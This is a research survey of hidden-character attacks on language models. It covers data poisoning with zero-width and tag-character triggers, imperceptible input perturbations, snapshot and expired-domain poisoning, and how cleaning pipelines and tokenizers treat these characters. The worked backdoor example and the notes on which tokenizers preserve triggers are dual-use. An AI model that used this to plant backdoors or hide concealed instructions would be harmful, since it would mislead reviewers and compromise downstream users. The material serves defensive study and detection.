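# Poisoning language-model training data and model files with hidden characters: the evidence and the means of detection

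## What hidden characters are and where they can enter a model's supply chain

A hidden character is a Unicode character that normally shows nothing on screen but is present in the stored text that software reads. Most hidden characters have ordinary uses, such as joining letters or marking where a line may break. They matter for the security of language models because the models learn from more stored text than anyone could read, and the people who check that text mostly look at it on a screen. Someone who can add text to a model's training data, or alter the files that accompany a finished model, may be able to make changes that a human reviewer misses. Researchers have studied this kind of tampering since at least 2020.

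### Stored text and displayed text

Unicode, the text standard that almost all current software follows, assigns every character a number called a code point, written as "U+" and a hexadecimal value. The Latin letter "a" is U+0061. An encoding such as UTF-8 stores each code point as one to four bytes. To display text, a program decodes the bytes into code points, acts on any control characters, and draws the shape that the font supplies for each of the rest. The displayed text can therefore differ from the stored text. The doctoral thesis *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) gives the example of a string that looks like "123" but contains 100 characters, because the other 97 are zero-width non-joiners, for which the font draws nothing.

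When a font lacks a character, most programs show a box or a question mark in its place, so the character's presence is still visible. This happens with Linear B, an ancient Greek script that few fonts cover. Private-use characters, code points that the Unicode standard leaves for anyone to define, are an exception. The security catalogue MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026) notes that they typically come out blank when no font defines them. Font designers could also choose to draw the characters that are designed to be invisible in Unicode. "Hidden" therefore describes how common software usually displays a character.

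### The kinds of hidden character and their ordinary uses

The Unicode Standard's chapter *Special Areas and Format Characters* gives the purpose of most of these characters. Zero-width characters take up no space. The zero-width space (U+200B) marks a possible word or line break in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which do not put visible spaces between words. The zero-width joiner (U+200D) signals a closer connection between its neighbours, and the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) signals a looser one. In Indic scripts the two select between forms of a consonant. The non-joiner is needed to write the Persian plural suffix, and the Unicode Consortium warns that removing it changes the text's meaning or makes it meaningless. Some emoji also depend on the joiner. For example, the woman astronaut consists of a woman, a joiner and a rocket. A cleaning program that deleted every zero-width character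 would damage text in these languages and break these emoji.

Tag characters (from U+E0000) mirror the ASCII letters, digits and symbols, so they can spell out words that do not appear on screen. Unicode introduced them to label the language of a passage, deprecated them because that proved complicated and unnecessary, and later brought them back for emoji. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales each consist of a black flag, a region code in tag characters and a closing tag. Software that does not support tags shows only the black flag. The Unicode Consortium limits such a sequence to 32 code points, so a paragraph of tag characters cannot be a valid emoji.

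A variation selector specifies a particular form of the character before it. U+FE0F specifies the colourful emoji version of a symbol that also has a plain text version, and other selectors distinguish forms of Chinese characters and Mongolian letters. The Unicode Consortium lists the permitted combinations. A selector used in any other combination changes nothing on screen but remains in the text.

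Direction controls tell display software in which order to draw characters. They exist because Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left and often share a line with left-to-right text. Some of these controls, called overrides, can make stored text appear in almost any order. ASCII control characters are older and date from the teletype era. Tabs and line feeds are still in everyday use. Others, such as the null character and the bell, rarely have a legitimate use in prose, and the backspace can make some programs erase the character before it.

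Homoglyphs, unlike hidden characters, are visible. The Cyrillic "а" (U+0430), for example, looks like the Latin "a" but has a different code point. Boucher found that Google Translate rendered "paypal" with one Cyrillic "а" as the Russian word for "father" instead of the company's name. A filter that removes only invisible characters will miss such substitutions. Attack studies often group homoglyphs and hidden characters together as "imperceptible", but a result for one may not hold for the other.

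### How training works, and how poisoning changes it

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, or single characters or bytes, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Some tokenizers replace everything outside the vocabulary with a single unknown token, written [UNK]. Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to predict missing or following tokens across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as answering questions or sorting messages.

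Data poisoning means putting chosen examples into either kind of training data to change the trained model. One possible aim is a backdoor, which is behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger.

In a made-up example, a developer fine-tunes a classifier on 10,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. An attacker has put a zero-width space into 100 of the negative reviews and changed their labels to "positive". The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has poisoned, is 1%. If the attack works, the classifier learns to associate this character, the trigger, with the "positive" label but still handles ordinary reviews well, so a routine accuracy test doesn't reveal the attack. A tester who knows the trigger then adds it to 500 new negative reviews, and the classifier labels 450 of them positive. The attack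 success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output, is 90%.

That figure needs a comparison, because an odd character can cause errors even in an unpoisoned model. The tester should also run the same 500 reviews through a clean copy of the classifier. If the clean copy classifies 200 of them as positive, a good part of the apparent success comes from the disturbed text, not the poisoning.

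### From web page to user

Boucher describes a software supply chain as the process by which many products share reusable components, and notes that one successful attack on a shared component can reach all of them. Language models have such a chain. It begins with a web page, whose author may have included hidden characters on purpose or by accident. A crawler downloads the page, other programs extract and filter its text, and the result joins a corpus, the collection of text used for training. A tokenizer converts the corpus into tokens, often after normalisation, which rewrites equivalent spellings into one form. Training on those tokens produces the weights. The developer may then publish the model as a folder of files, which other people download, perhaps fine-tune, and put in front of users.

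The first point of entry is the dataset. An attacker may need no access to the developer, only a page that a crawler visits or a contribution to a dataset that others reuse. The poisoned text has to survive extraction and filtering, and it can influence the model only through training. Attackers could also target the extraction software. *Invisible Threats* (2023) describes a backdoor in optical character recognition, the software that turns images of text into text. The backdoor makes the software add invisible characters to its output when an image contains the attacker's pattern.

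Tampering with the tokenizer requires more access, since the attacker must alter the program or its vocabulary file. It also has a wider effect, because the same tokenizer normally processes the training text and, later, everything a user types. A changed tokenizer can alter what the model receives without changing the weights.

The last way in is through the distribution files, which come with the weights. They include settings, documentation, sometimes code, and the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Many are plain text files that people inspect in an editor, if at all. An attacker who changes one doesn't need to influence training but does have to get the altered folder to victims. The tokenizer is usually in the same folder, so a single download can contain both a tampered tokenizer and tampered distribution files.

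### Trigger, carrier and noise

A hidden character can cause harm in different ways, and evidence for one is of little use in judging the others. A character used as a trigger has no meaning to the model until the model learns one in training. *BadNL* (2020), an early study of backdoors in text classifiers, lists three zero-width characters and several ASCII control characters, including the null character and the bell, for use in triggers. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) uses homoglyphs as triggers.

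A hidden character can act as a carrier, holding part of a concealed text. Tag characters suit this use because each corresponds to an ASCII character, but any two hidden characters can serve as a code if the receiving software can decode it. Hiding text this way doesn't require poisoning. For example, MITRE ATT&CK describes attackers hiding instructions for an AI system in emails and documents that it will later process.

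Some hidden characters are noise, carrying neither a message nor a signal. Scattered through a corpus, they split words into unfamiliar pieces and make otherwise identical passages look different to a program that compares them, which can spoil the data. This can happen by accident. For example, U+FEFF marks the byte order at the start of some files, and the Unicode Consortium notes that careless joining of files can leave it in the middle of the text. A hidden character in a dataset is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

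### Altering the input of a finished model

Much of the research on hidden characters concerns attacks that change only the text a finished model receives. These attacks are not poisoning, because they leave the training data and weights unchanged, and the model behaves normally once the characters are removed from the input. A backdoor stays in the weights, so removing the trigger from one input does not stop the model from responding to the next input that contains it.

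*Fall of Giants* (2021) reported such an attack on commercial text-analysis services, using 24 zero-width characters. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) extended the attack to four kinds of change to the text, only some of which use hidden characters.

| Change | What a reader sees | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | The original text | Extra tokens, often unknown tokens; a word with a hidden character inside may break into pieces |
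| Homoglyphs | Text that looks the same | A rare token or an unknown token where a familiar word stood |
| Reorderings | The original text | The characters in their stored order, together with the direction controls |
| Deletions | The original text, if the software carries out the backspace | The characters that the backspace erased from view, as well as the backspace itself |

In one example of reordering, a payment instruction shows account 1234 on the screen, but the digits are stored as 4321, and the French translation has the money going to account 4321.

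Boucher and colleagues assumed an attacker who can submit text to a model as often as they like and see the output, but not the model's internal workings. A search program tried different positions for the changes and kept those that did the most damage, with a limit of between zero and five changes per text. They attacked five open-source and three commercial models from Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared models. The models' tasks were translation, toxic comment detection, name recognition, sentiment analysis, and textual entailment, which means judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. They found that a single change could significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance and that three could break most of the models.

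In his thesis, Boucher reports that homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions degraded the performance of IBM's toxic-comment detector by up to 75%. With five changes, an attacker could make the entailment model give a chosen answer in up to 80.0% of cases, compared with about a third with no changes. The attack on name recognition reached 90.2%, though by a generous measure that counted a success when any one token received the attacker's label. All these figures come from the best alteration that the search found, so they describe what a determined attacker could do, not the effect of stray characters. Still, Boucher reports that when he made examples by hand, the first or second random attempt tended to succeed, particularly against classifiers.

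Deletions are awkward to deliver in practice because most systems do not copy deleted characters to the clipboard, and they leave visible traces in most web browsers. *Bad Characters* (2021) mostly targeted small, specialised models, but work on this type of attack has continued. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) applies the same four kinds of change to source code that GPT models have to interpret. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam filters, found that invisible characters and homoglyphs survived when messages were sent between phones by SMS and by its successor RCS, and that they looked the same on Android and iOS.

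Boucher proposes several defences, including rendering the text as an image and reading it back. The result in the thesis most relevant to poisoning may be that invisible characters had no effect on the models for detecting toxic comments, recognizing names and classifying sentiment, although the other kinds of change did. Boucher suggests that either the models had learned to cope with these characters because they were already in the training data, or the tokenizers discarded them. If the tokenizers discarded them, the characters could not have served as backdoor triggers in these models either, because they could not have affected the weights during training.

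## How hidden characters get into datasets and which ones survive cleaning

Boucher's suggestion that some models had already been trained on invisible characters assumes that such characters reach training data through ordinary data collection. An attacker who wants to use one as a trigger also has to get text containing it into a corpus, and the character has to survive the corpus builders' processing. Researchers have measured these two steps separately. The studies of the first step used visible text and images, so any conclusion about hidden characters depends on combining the two sets of results.

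### Comments on other people's pages

Most pretraining text comes from crawls of the public web, and anyone can publish a web page. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists Wikipedia, social media and news platforms as places where attackers could insert text, and adds that search-engine optimisation could steer crawlers towards it. Many sites also let strangers add text through comment sections.

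In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment on someone else's page would end up in a training corpus. They sampled 181,857 pages from a recent crawl by Common Crawl, an organisation that publishes copies of much of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced the comments in their own copies of those pages with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got past the filters. Multiplying the three shares gives a success rate of about 0.13%, or roughly one in every 750 pages an attacker tries.

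That is a small share of a very large number of pages. All of Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Earlier research found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor into a pretrained model. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get that many through. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could manage this, but they didn't post anything on real websites, and they note that protections against bots could lower the true share. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, failed completely because their text does not appear in the page source that Common Crawl stores.

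They also trained small models on text containing such comments. When 0.1% of the training tokens came from comments favouring one brand over a rival, their largest model (1.3 billion weights) preferred that brand in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions cut the gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. All of this poison was visible, persuasive text. A hidden trigger works differently, so the training results do not carry over, but the estimate of how many pages get through is still useful.

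### Snapshots, expired domains and uploaded datasets

Wikipedia's editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but it can still enter datasets because dataset builders download periodic snapshots, which keep any vandalism present when an article is copied. The snapshot program works through the articles in a predictable order. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that they could usually predict to within about half an hour when the program would reach a given English article. They also found that about 32% of reversions over 18 months of edits took more than an hour. From these figures they estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. For other languages the estimates ran from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, and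 they expect that rate limits and bans would keep a real attacker well below these shares.

The estimate may be too low for hidden characters in one respect, because it assumes that editors would revert a malicious edit as quickly as ordinary vandalism, and an edit that changes nothing on screen is harder to notice. Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia process articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day and include the reversions that trusted moderators make in that time. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. But both defences depend on somebody spotting the edit, which the researchers acknowledge may be difficult when a change affects only machines and looks valid to a human reviewer.

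Other datasets are lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the content. If the owner of a listed domain lets the registration lapse, someone else can buy the domain and serve different content to everyone who later downloads the dataset. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's builders and its users see different content. In 2022 they looked up every domain in ten such datasets and counted the expired ones that a registrar was selling. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images. For $1,000, the share ranged across the datasets from 0.02% to 0.79% according to the paper's text, and from 0.01% to 0.61% according to its table.

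To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each one and logged the requests for six months. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned an error message instead. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack and found none.

Split-view poisoning matters less for hidden characters than one might infer from these figures. In the captioned-image datasets, the captions are part of the published list, so someone who buys a domain can change the picture but not the words. A corpus whose users download the text of web pages themselves would be more exposed. Carlini and colleagues include one collection of web text, Falcon RefinedWeb. Expired domains hosted 0.24% of its data, and an attacker could control at least 0.02% by buying $1,000 worth of domains.

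Since 2023, six of the datasets have added cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change with any change to the file. img2dataset, the most popular download tool for these datasets, can check them. But hash checks also reject images that have changed harmlessly. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because website owners had resized or re-encoded the rest. Perhaps for this reason, the hashes for LAION-400M are optional. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes. Graf and colleagues have since followed planted text through extraction and filtering, which Carlini and colleagues did not do.

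Hashes and delays don't help if the poison is in the dataset from the start. Carlini and colleagues assume in their main analysis that dataset maintainers are honest, but they note that a compromised maintainer could distribute malicious data. Downloading a dataset that a stranger uploaded to a sharing site carries the same risk. A matching hash confirms that the copy is the one the uploader published, but the text may still contain hidden characters. Carlini and colleagues recommend public logs of what maintainers distribute, which would at least reveal whether different users received different versions.

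### What websites, PDFs and chatbots preserve

The most detailed tests of whether hidden characters survive processing come from researchers who want them to survive. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) insert sequences of invisible characters into documents before publication, so that a model fine-tuned on the documents may later reproduce a sequence and reveal what it learned from. The method would fail if ordinary processing removed the characters, so the tests also show defenders how far they can rely on that processing to remove them.

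Li and colleagues started with the 235 code points in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories. They displayed each one in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and discarded those that showed a symbol or disturbed the layout. That left 130, though they caution that some may become visible in other software. They then passed the 130 characters through websites, documents, chatbots and cleaning pipelines.

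| Where the characters went | Characters that came back unchanged, out of 130 |
|---|---|
| Text copied from GitHub, Reddit, LinkedIn and Wikipedia | 130 on each site |
| Page source, Wikipedia | 130 |
| Page source, LinkedIn | 25, with the other 105 in escaped form |
| Page source, Reddit | 0, with all 130 in escaped form |
| PDF, text extracted by a script | 20 |
| PDF, text copied from Evince or Gmail's viewer | 20 |
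| PDF, text copied from Chrome | 19 |
| PDF, text copied from Acrobat Reader | 6 |
| PDF, text copied from Firefox | 0 |
| DeepSeek chatbot | 130, typed or in a text file |
| Le Chat chatbot | 130 if typed; 0 from a text file, with all 130 in escaped form |
| ChatGPT | 32 if typed, 33 from a text file |
| Cleaning pipelines of C4, CCNet, RedPajama, Dolma and FineWeb | 130 in each |
| Cleaning pipeline of the Pile | 123 |

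None of the four websites removed any of the characters. An escaped character appears in the source as a visible code. Li and colleagues count escaped characters as recoverable, and in principle they are, but whether the hidden character reaches a corpus depends on the extraction software. Software that decodes the code would restore the hidden character. Otherwise the code would stay in the text as visible symbols, which a reviewer or filter is more likely to catch.

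PDFs lost most of the characters. Twenty survived in a file made with one Python library and the font DejaVu Sans, but only 2 survived with Helvetica. If other PDFs resemble the test file, a corpus built from them is less likely to contain hidden characters that someone put in the original document. It may still contain hidden characters from other sources. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes an open pipeline for cleaning scanned books, notes that text-recognition software sometimes adds zero-width spaces.

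The chatbot tests cover text that people paste into a chat window or upload. Li and colleagues asked each chatbot to repeat the text exactly, and ChatGPT was the only one to lose characters altogether. A filter aimed at tag characters would produce its figure of 33 if the 130 test characters included all 97 tag characters in Unicode's Format category. Tag characters would then make up about three-quarters of the test set, so a total out of 130 may largely reflect how a piece of software treats that one block.

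### Six rebuilt cleaning pipelines

Before crawled text becomes a finished corpus, builders run it through a cleaning pipeline, a series of programs that repair, filter and deduplicate it. Companies rarely publish their pipelines, so Li and colleagues rebuilt those of six open corpora, using the official code where possible, adapting it where necessary, and writing the missing parts from the descriptions in the papers. They then took a representative sentence from their marked documents, substituted each of the 130 characters in turn, and ran every version through all six pipelines.

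Five of the six pipelines removed none of the characters. The Pile's pipeline removed only the byte order mark (U+FEFF) and the six deprecated formatting characters from U+206A to U+206F. The zero-width space, the joiners and the other characters most useful to an attacker survived all six pipelines.

The Python library ftfy, which repairs garbled text, also removes these seven characters by default, according to ftfy's *"Fixer" functions*. The match suggests that the Pile's pipeline used ftfy or something like it. If so, the Pile lost these characters as a by-product of fixing encoding errors, whether or not anyone was thinking about security.

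Most of the other cleaning steps in such pipelines keep or discard whole documents, so they cannot remove individual characters. The filters that Graf and colleagues describe for Dolma 3 work this way. Rules check each document's length, word length, ratio of symbols to words and repetition. A language classifier keeps documents that it scores as at least 65% likely to be English. Another classifier scores each document's quality, and the pipeline discards those below the threshold for their topic. Documents that pass all of these filters enter the corpus unchanged.

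Suppose a quality filter keeps documents that score above 0.5. A long news article with one stray zero-width space scores 0.8 and enters the corpus with the character intact. A short forum post with hidden characters inside most of its words scores 0.3, perhaps because the classifier no longer recognises the words, and the filter drops the whole post, including the hidden characters. Li and colleagues saw that hidden characters could lower a text's quality score in some pipelines, and they rightly don't count this as removal. A dataset builder who knows how many such documents a filter rejected still doesn't know how many hidden characters remain in the documents it accepted.

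Filtering by document also means that planted text is mostly kept or removed along with its page. In tests by Graf and colleagues, 28.8% of pages with planted comments passed the rules, 40.4% of those passed the English checks, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter, so 5.5% survived overall. Pages that kept their natural comments survived slightly more often, at 7.2%, but Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant.

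The result for the six pipelines may not hold generally. The corpora date from 2020 to 2024. The pipelines are reconstructions, and a company's private pipeline may be stricter or looser. The set of 130 characters also leaves out variation selectors, which Unicode classes as marks, and homoglyphs, which are ordinary letters.

The test may also have skipped an important step. Li and colleagues fed in plain sentences, but a real pipeline usually has to extract text from web pages first. Some corpus builders do this with a program called Trafilatura, whose source code includes a cleaning function that keeps only characters Python classes as printable or as white space. Python does not count format characters as printable, so the function should delete zero-width characters, tag characters and direction controls, along with the joiners that Persian spelling and some emoji need. It should keep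 variation selectors. A corpus extracted with Trafilatura may therefore contain far fewer hidden characters than the pipeline tests imply. Dolma 3 uses a different extractor, Resiliparse, which Graf and colleagues did not test with hidden characters.

Heavier processing does remove the marks. In a separate test on 2,000 documents, Li and colleagues applied generic edits that people use to erase watermarks. Lowercasing the text, adding typos, and swapping words or replacing them with synonyms left at least 99.7% of the marks detectable. Randomly repeating or deleting 5% of the tokens left 58.4%. Paraphrasing the text with a language model, or translating it into French or Russian and back, left none. Some developers now have models rewrite web pages into synthetic training text, and hidden characters are unlikely to survive that. Li and colleagues point out that rewriting a whole corpus takes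 a lot of computing power and can lower the quality of the data.

### What newer corpora document

Several descriptions of open corpora and datasets from 2025 and 2026 mention a step that strips hidden characters, but the steps differ and some are vague. *Institutional Books* is among the clearest. Its pipeline first applies NFC, a standard normalisation that combines a letter and a separate accent into one character, and then removes the zero-width space, which *Institutional Books* calls common practice. This takes a separate step because NFC leaves zero-width characters in place. The pipeline also applies a harsher normalisation, but only to decide whether two passages are duplicates, and never stores the output. This is sensible, since hidden characters can otherwise disguise duplicates.

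Builders who work with languages that need hidden characters tend to be more selective. *Matina* (2025), on a Persian corpus of 73 billion tokens, describes keeping the "half-space" (the zero-width non-joiner) in words that require it and removing characters that its builders classed as non-standard. *L3Cube-MahaPOS* (2026) describes a much smaller Marathi dataset for part-of-speech tagging, whose builders kept joiners where they change a word's appearance and removed them where they have no effect. That rule is probably close to ideal, but applying it takes knowledge of the script, which a builder processing hundreds of languages may not have.

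*CorIL* (2025), on translation data for Indian languages, describes dropping every sentence with characters outside the valid range for its language, much as a document filter drops whole documents. This check should remove sentences with tag characters, but whether it removes those with joiners depends on how the builders defined the range.

*Sunflower* (2025), on pretraining text for Ugandan languages, mentions "removing control characters" without listing them. Unicode's Control category covers the old teletype codes, while zero-width characters, joiners and tag characters are in the Format category. A program that removes only the Control category would leave the Format characters in the text. Many programmers use "control characters" more loosely, however, so the Ugandan corpus may well be cleaner than a strict reading suggests.

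Knowing which tool cleaned a dataset may not be enough to tell which hidden characters survived. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) describes running ftfy on documents with badly encoded characters before pretraining. The library's current documentation states that it deliberately keeps joiners, because they affect how text looks, and tag characters, because flag emoji now use them. The zero-width space is not on its removal list either. A comment in Debian's copy of the library's test file, *test_characters.py*, notes that ftfy "used to remove" tag characters. Two corpora whose builders both report using ftfy can therefore differ in whether they keep tag characters, the ones best suited to concealed messages, depending on the version each builder used.

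## What tokenizers do with hidden characters

A hidden character that survives cleaning next reaches the tokenizer, the last program to process the text before the model. Some tokenizers delete the character, while others replace it with a space or an unknown token, or encode it as one or more tokens. Boucher could not tell whether the classifiers that ignored invisible characters had learned to handle them or had never received them. For one large family of models, the published tokenizer code makes it much more likely that the models never received the characters.

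### Normalisation forms

Some tokenizers normalise text before they split it. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines the standard ways to do this. A normalising program looks up each character in a table and replaces it with its component parts, if any are listed. It repeats this until nothing is left to replace, then sorts any accents into a fixed order.

NFC uses only replacements that should never change how text looks or behaves, such as "C" plus a combining cedilla for "Ç", then rejoins the parts wherever Unicode has a single character for them. NFKC also replaces characters with equivalents that may look different. It turns the "fi" ligature into two letters, a superscript 5 into an ordinary 5, and a non-breaking space into a plain space. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text because it can erase distinctions that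 affect meaning.

Most hidden characters have no entry in the table, so both forms leave them in place. Neither form changes ASCII text, so the null, bell and backspace characters also remain.

NFKC_Casefold, which the core Unicode Standard defines separately, combines NFKC with lowercasing and also deletes the characters that Unicode classes as "default ignorable". Software that doesn't support these characters should display nothing in their place. They include zero-width characters, tag characters and variation selectors.

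| Character | NFC | NFKC | NFKC_Casefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space (U+200B) | Kept | Kept | Deleted |
| Tag character (such as U+E0061, the tag "a") | Kept | Kept | Deleted |
| Variation selector (U+FE0F) | Kept | Kept | Deleted |
| Cyrillic "е" (U+0435) | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Every form of normalization leaves the Cyrillic letter unchanged because Unicode treats it as a letter of another alphabet, not as a variant of the Latin "e". NFKC does replace some other look-alikes with ordinary letters, such as the full-width Latin letters used in East Asian text. NFKC_Casefold is a poor choice for cleaning a corpus because it converts capitals to lowercase and removes the joiners that Persian needs, but it suits comparisons, such as checks for duplicates.

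In practice, few tokenizers normalise much. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers, all of which already existed, and documented how each tokenizer works. Ten of the 14 apply no Unicode normalisation. Those of Qwen-3 and Aya use NFC, TokenMonster uses NFD (NFC without the final joining), and only the tokenizer of XGLM, a multilingual model, uses NFKC. Two of the 14, those of XGLM and multilingual BERT, normalise or remove zero-width characters, although multilingual BERT's uses none of the Unicode forms. Both must therefore have additional rules.

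### One word in three tokenizers

Take the word "password" with a zero-width space between "pass" and "word", and suppose that each tokenizer's vocabulary contains "password", "pass" and "word".

BERT, the 2018 Google model from which many text classifiers descend, has a word-piece tokenizer. The tokenizer takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of a word, then the longest that matches the start of what remains, and so on. If nothing matches at some point, it outputs a single [UNK] for the whole word. If a zero-width space inside a word reached this step and had no vocabulary entry, the model would receive [UNK] instead of the word.

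A standard BERT tokenizer removes the zero-width space before splitting the text into tokens. Google's original code, in a copy on the code-sharing site DagsHub, cleans the text first. The version in Hugging Face's tokenizer library, published on docs.rs, deletes the null character, the replacement character (U+FFFD) and everything in Unicode's "Other" group, which, according to a comment in the code, covers control, format, private-use and unassigned characters. It turns tabs and line breaks into spaces instead. The zero-width space is a format character, so the code deletes it, which rejoins the two halves of the word, and the model receives the ordinary token for "password".

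The same step deletes tag characters, direction controls and joiners, including the joiners in correctly spelled Persian. Variation selectors are not in the "Other" group, so the code removes them only when it strips accents, which by default it does only if it also converts the text to lower case. A case-sensitive BERT model may therefore still receive them. Homoglyphs pass through in every version. Developers can also switch off cleaning, so a particular copy of the BERT tokenizer may not do it. This code would explain why some classifiers ignored Boucher's invisible characters if those classifiers were descendants of BERT, as many were at the time.

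SentencePiece, another widely used tokenizer program, has built-in normalisation. Its default rules are NFKC with some additions, one of which turns the zero-width space into an ordinary space. The text becomes "pass word", and the model receives the tokens for "pass" and "word", as it would if someone had typed the space by mistake. Developers can choose other rules, however. Altıntaş and colleagues list the tokenizers of Phi-3 and Gemma-2, which split text in the SentencePiece style, among those that keep zero-width characters as tokens.

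The byte-level design comes from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Its vocabulary has a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, so it can encode any text, plus longer tokens for sequences that were frequent in the text used to build it. The zero-width space is three bytes in UTF-8 (E2, 80 and 8B). When it appears inside "password", the tokenizer first separates letters from other characters, which gives "pass", the hidden character and "word". It then merges bytes as far as its vocabulary allows. The hidden character becomes one token if the vocabulary has an entry for the whole three-byte sequence, and two or three tokens otherwise. The bytes E2 and 80 also begin the curly quotation marks and the en dash, so when the character splits, the last byte may be all that identifies it. Either way, the model receives "pass" and "word" with an unusual token or sequence of tokens between them.

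Eleven of the 14 tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues describe keep zero-width characters as tokens. ByT5, a Google model without a learned vocabulary, always receives each one as three separate bytes.

Mistral's models and the first two generations of Llama use a variant that *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) calls byte-fallback. Every ordinary token must be valid text, and the tokenizer uses single-byte tokens only for characters that have no token of their own. A hidden character therefore becomes either one token or one token per byte.

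Neither design can produce an unknown token as long as the vocabulary contains every byte. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026), a study of Indian scripts, reports that TinyLlama's unknown-token rate on Odia text is 0.0%, even though 93.6% of the tokens it produces there carry no lexical content. Hidden characters likewise do not raise this rate, so a developer who monitors it while preparing a dataset will not notice them that way.

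Some tokenizers also lose characters by mistake. *TokEval* (2026) notes that Hugging Face's library leaves byte fallback off by default, and describes three tokenizers, trained for the study, that could not represent 32 of the 256 bytes and silently deleted them. If a hidden character contains one of those bytes, the model may receive only a fragment of the character.

### Counts for ten tokenizers

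In their provenance study, Li and colleagues found that their 130 invisible characters mostly survived websites and cleaning pipelines. They also tested the characters on ten tokenizers. They first checked that each character produced at least one token by itself, then inserted it between the letter "A" and a following space and counted the extra tokens.

| Tokenizer | Four extra tokens | Three | Two | One | None |
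|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 | 42 | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (shared tokenizer) | 0 | 106 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96 | 9 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 105 | 13 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 105 | 23 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| RoBERTa, OPT-125M and GPT-Neo-125M (same counts for each) | 95 | 12 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| flan-t5-small | 0 | 0 | 0 | 124 | 6 |
| t5-small | 0 | 0 | 0 | 124 | 6 (ignored) |

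Only t5-small, the tokenizer of a small Google model, ignored any characters. With flan-t5-small, a later relative, six characters added no token, and Li and colleagues conclude that these had merged with the "A". SentencePiece's default rules may explain this instead. They turn six format characters into spaces: the zero-width space, the two joiners, two direction marks and the byte order mark. The test string already had a space in that position, and SentencePiece normally collapses repeated spaces, so a second one would add no token. If so, both tokenizers lost the same six characters.

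Li and colleagues count the 124 characters that added one token each in the two T5 tokenizers as recognised, but probably all or most of them became the same unknown token. T5 uses this token for characters outside its limited vocabulary, which, as Altıntaş and colleagues mention, can't represent curly braces. The model could then detect that a character was there but not identify it. A message in tag characters would become a series of unknown tokens, and its text would be lost.

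The other eight tokenizers keep far more information, usually at three or four tokens per character. Tag characters take four bytes each in UTF-8, as do eight invisible characters for musical notation. If the test set included all 97 tag characters and those eight, they would explain the figure of 105 for Mistral and OpenLLaMA. The study groups both with the byte-level tokenizers, but the counts look more like byte fallback, since nearly every character became either a single token or one token per byte. GPT-4o's tokenizer used between one and four tokens per character. It is newer than GPT-4's but does not consistently use fewer tokens. It encoded 11 characters as one token each, compared with four characters for GPT-4's, but it encoded 64 characters as four tokens each, compared with none for GPT-4's.

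None of this is unique to hidden characters. When Li and colleagues ran the same test on 1,376 emoji, about 21% added exactly one token, compared with about 22% of the invisible characters.

### What a model can learn from each treatment

In the earlier made-up example, the attacker put a zero-width space in 100 negative film reviews and relabelled them. If the tokenizer deletes the character, the model receives 100 ordinary negative reviews with the wrong label. Nothing in their text distinguishes them from the correctly labelled ones, so the model has no trigger to learn, and the attack only adds a little noise to the labels.

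If the tokenizer turns the hidden character into a space, the model may learn to associate words split in two with the positive label. Reviews with stray spaces inside words could then trigger the backdoor too, making it easier to discover by accident. If the tokenizer instead turns the character into an unknown token, the attacker has a similar problem, because other unsupported symbols produce the same token.

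A byte-level tokenizer suits the attacker best because it gives all 100 poisoned reviews the same short token sequence, which hardly any other review contains. Training strengthens whatever helps to predict the label, and in this dataset the sequence predicts it perfectly. If a tokenizer or input filter deletes the character when the attacker later uses the trigger, the backdoor does not fire on that input.

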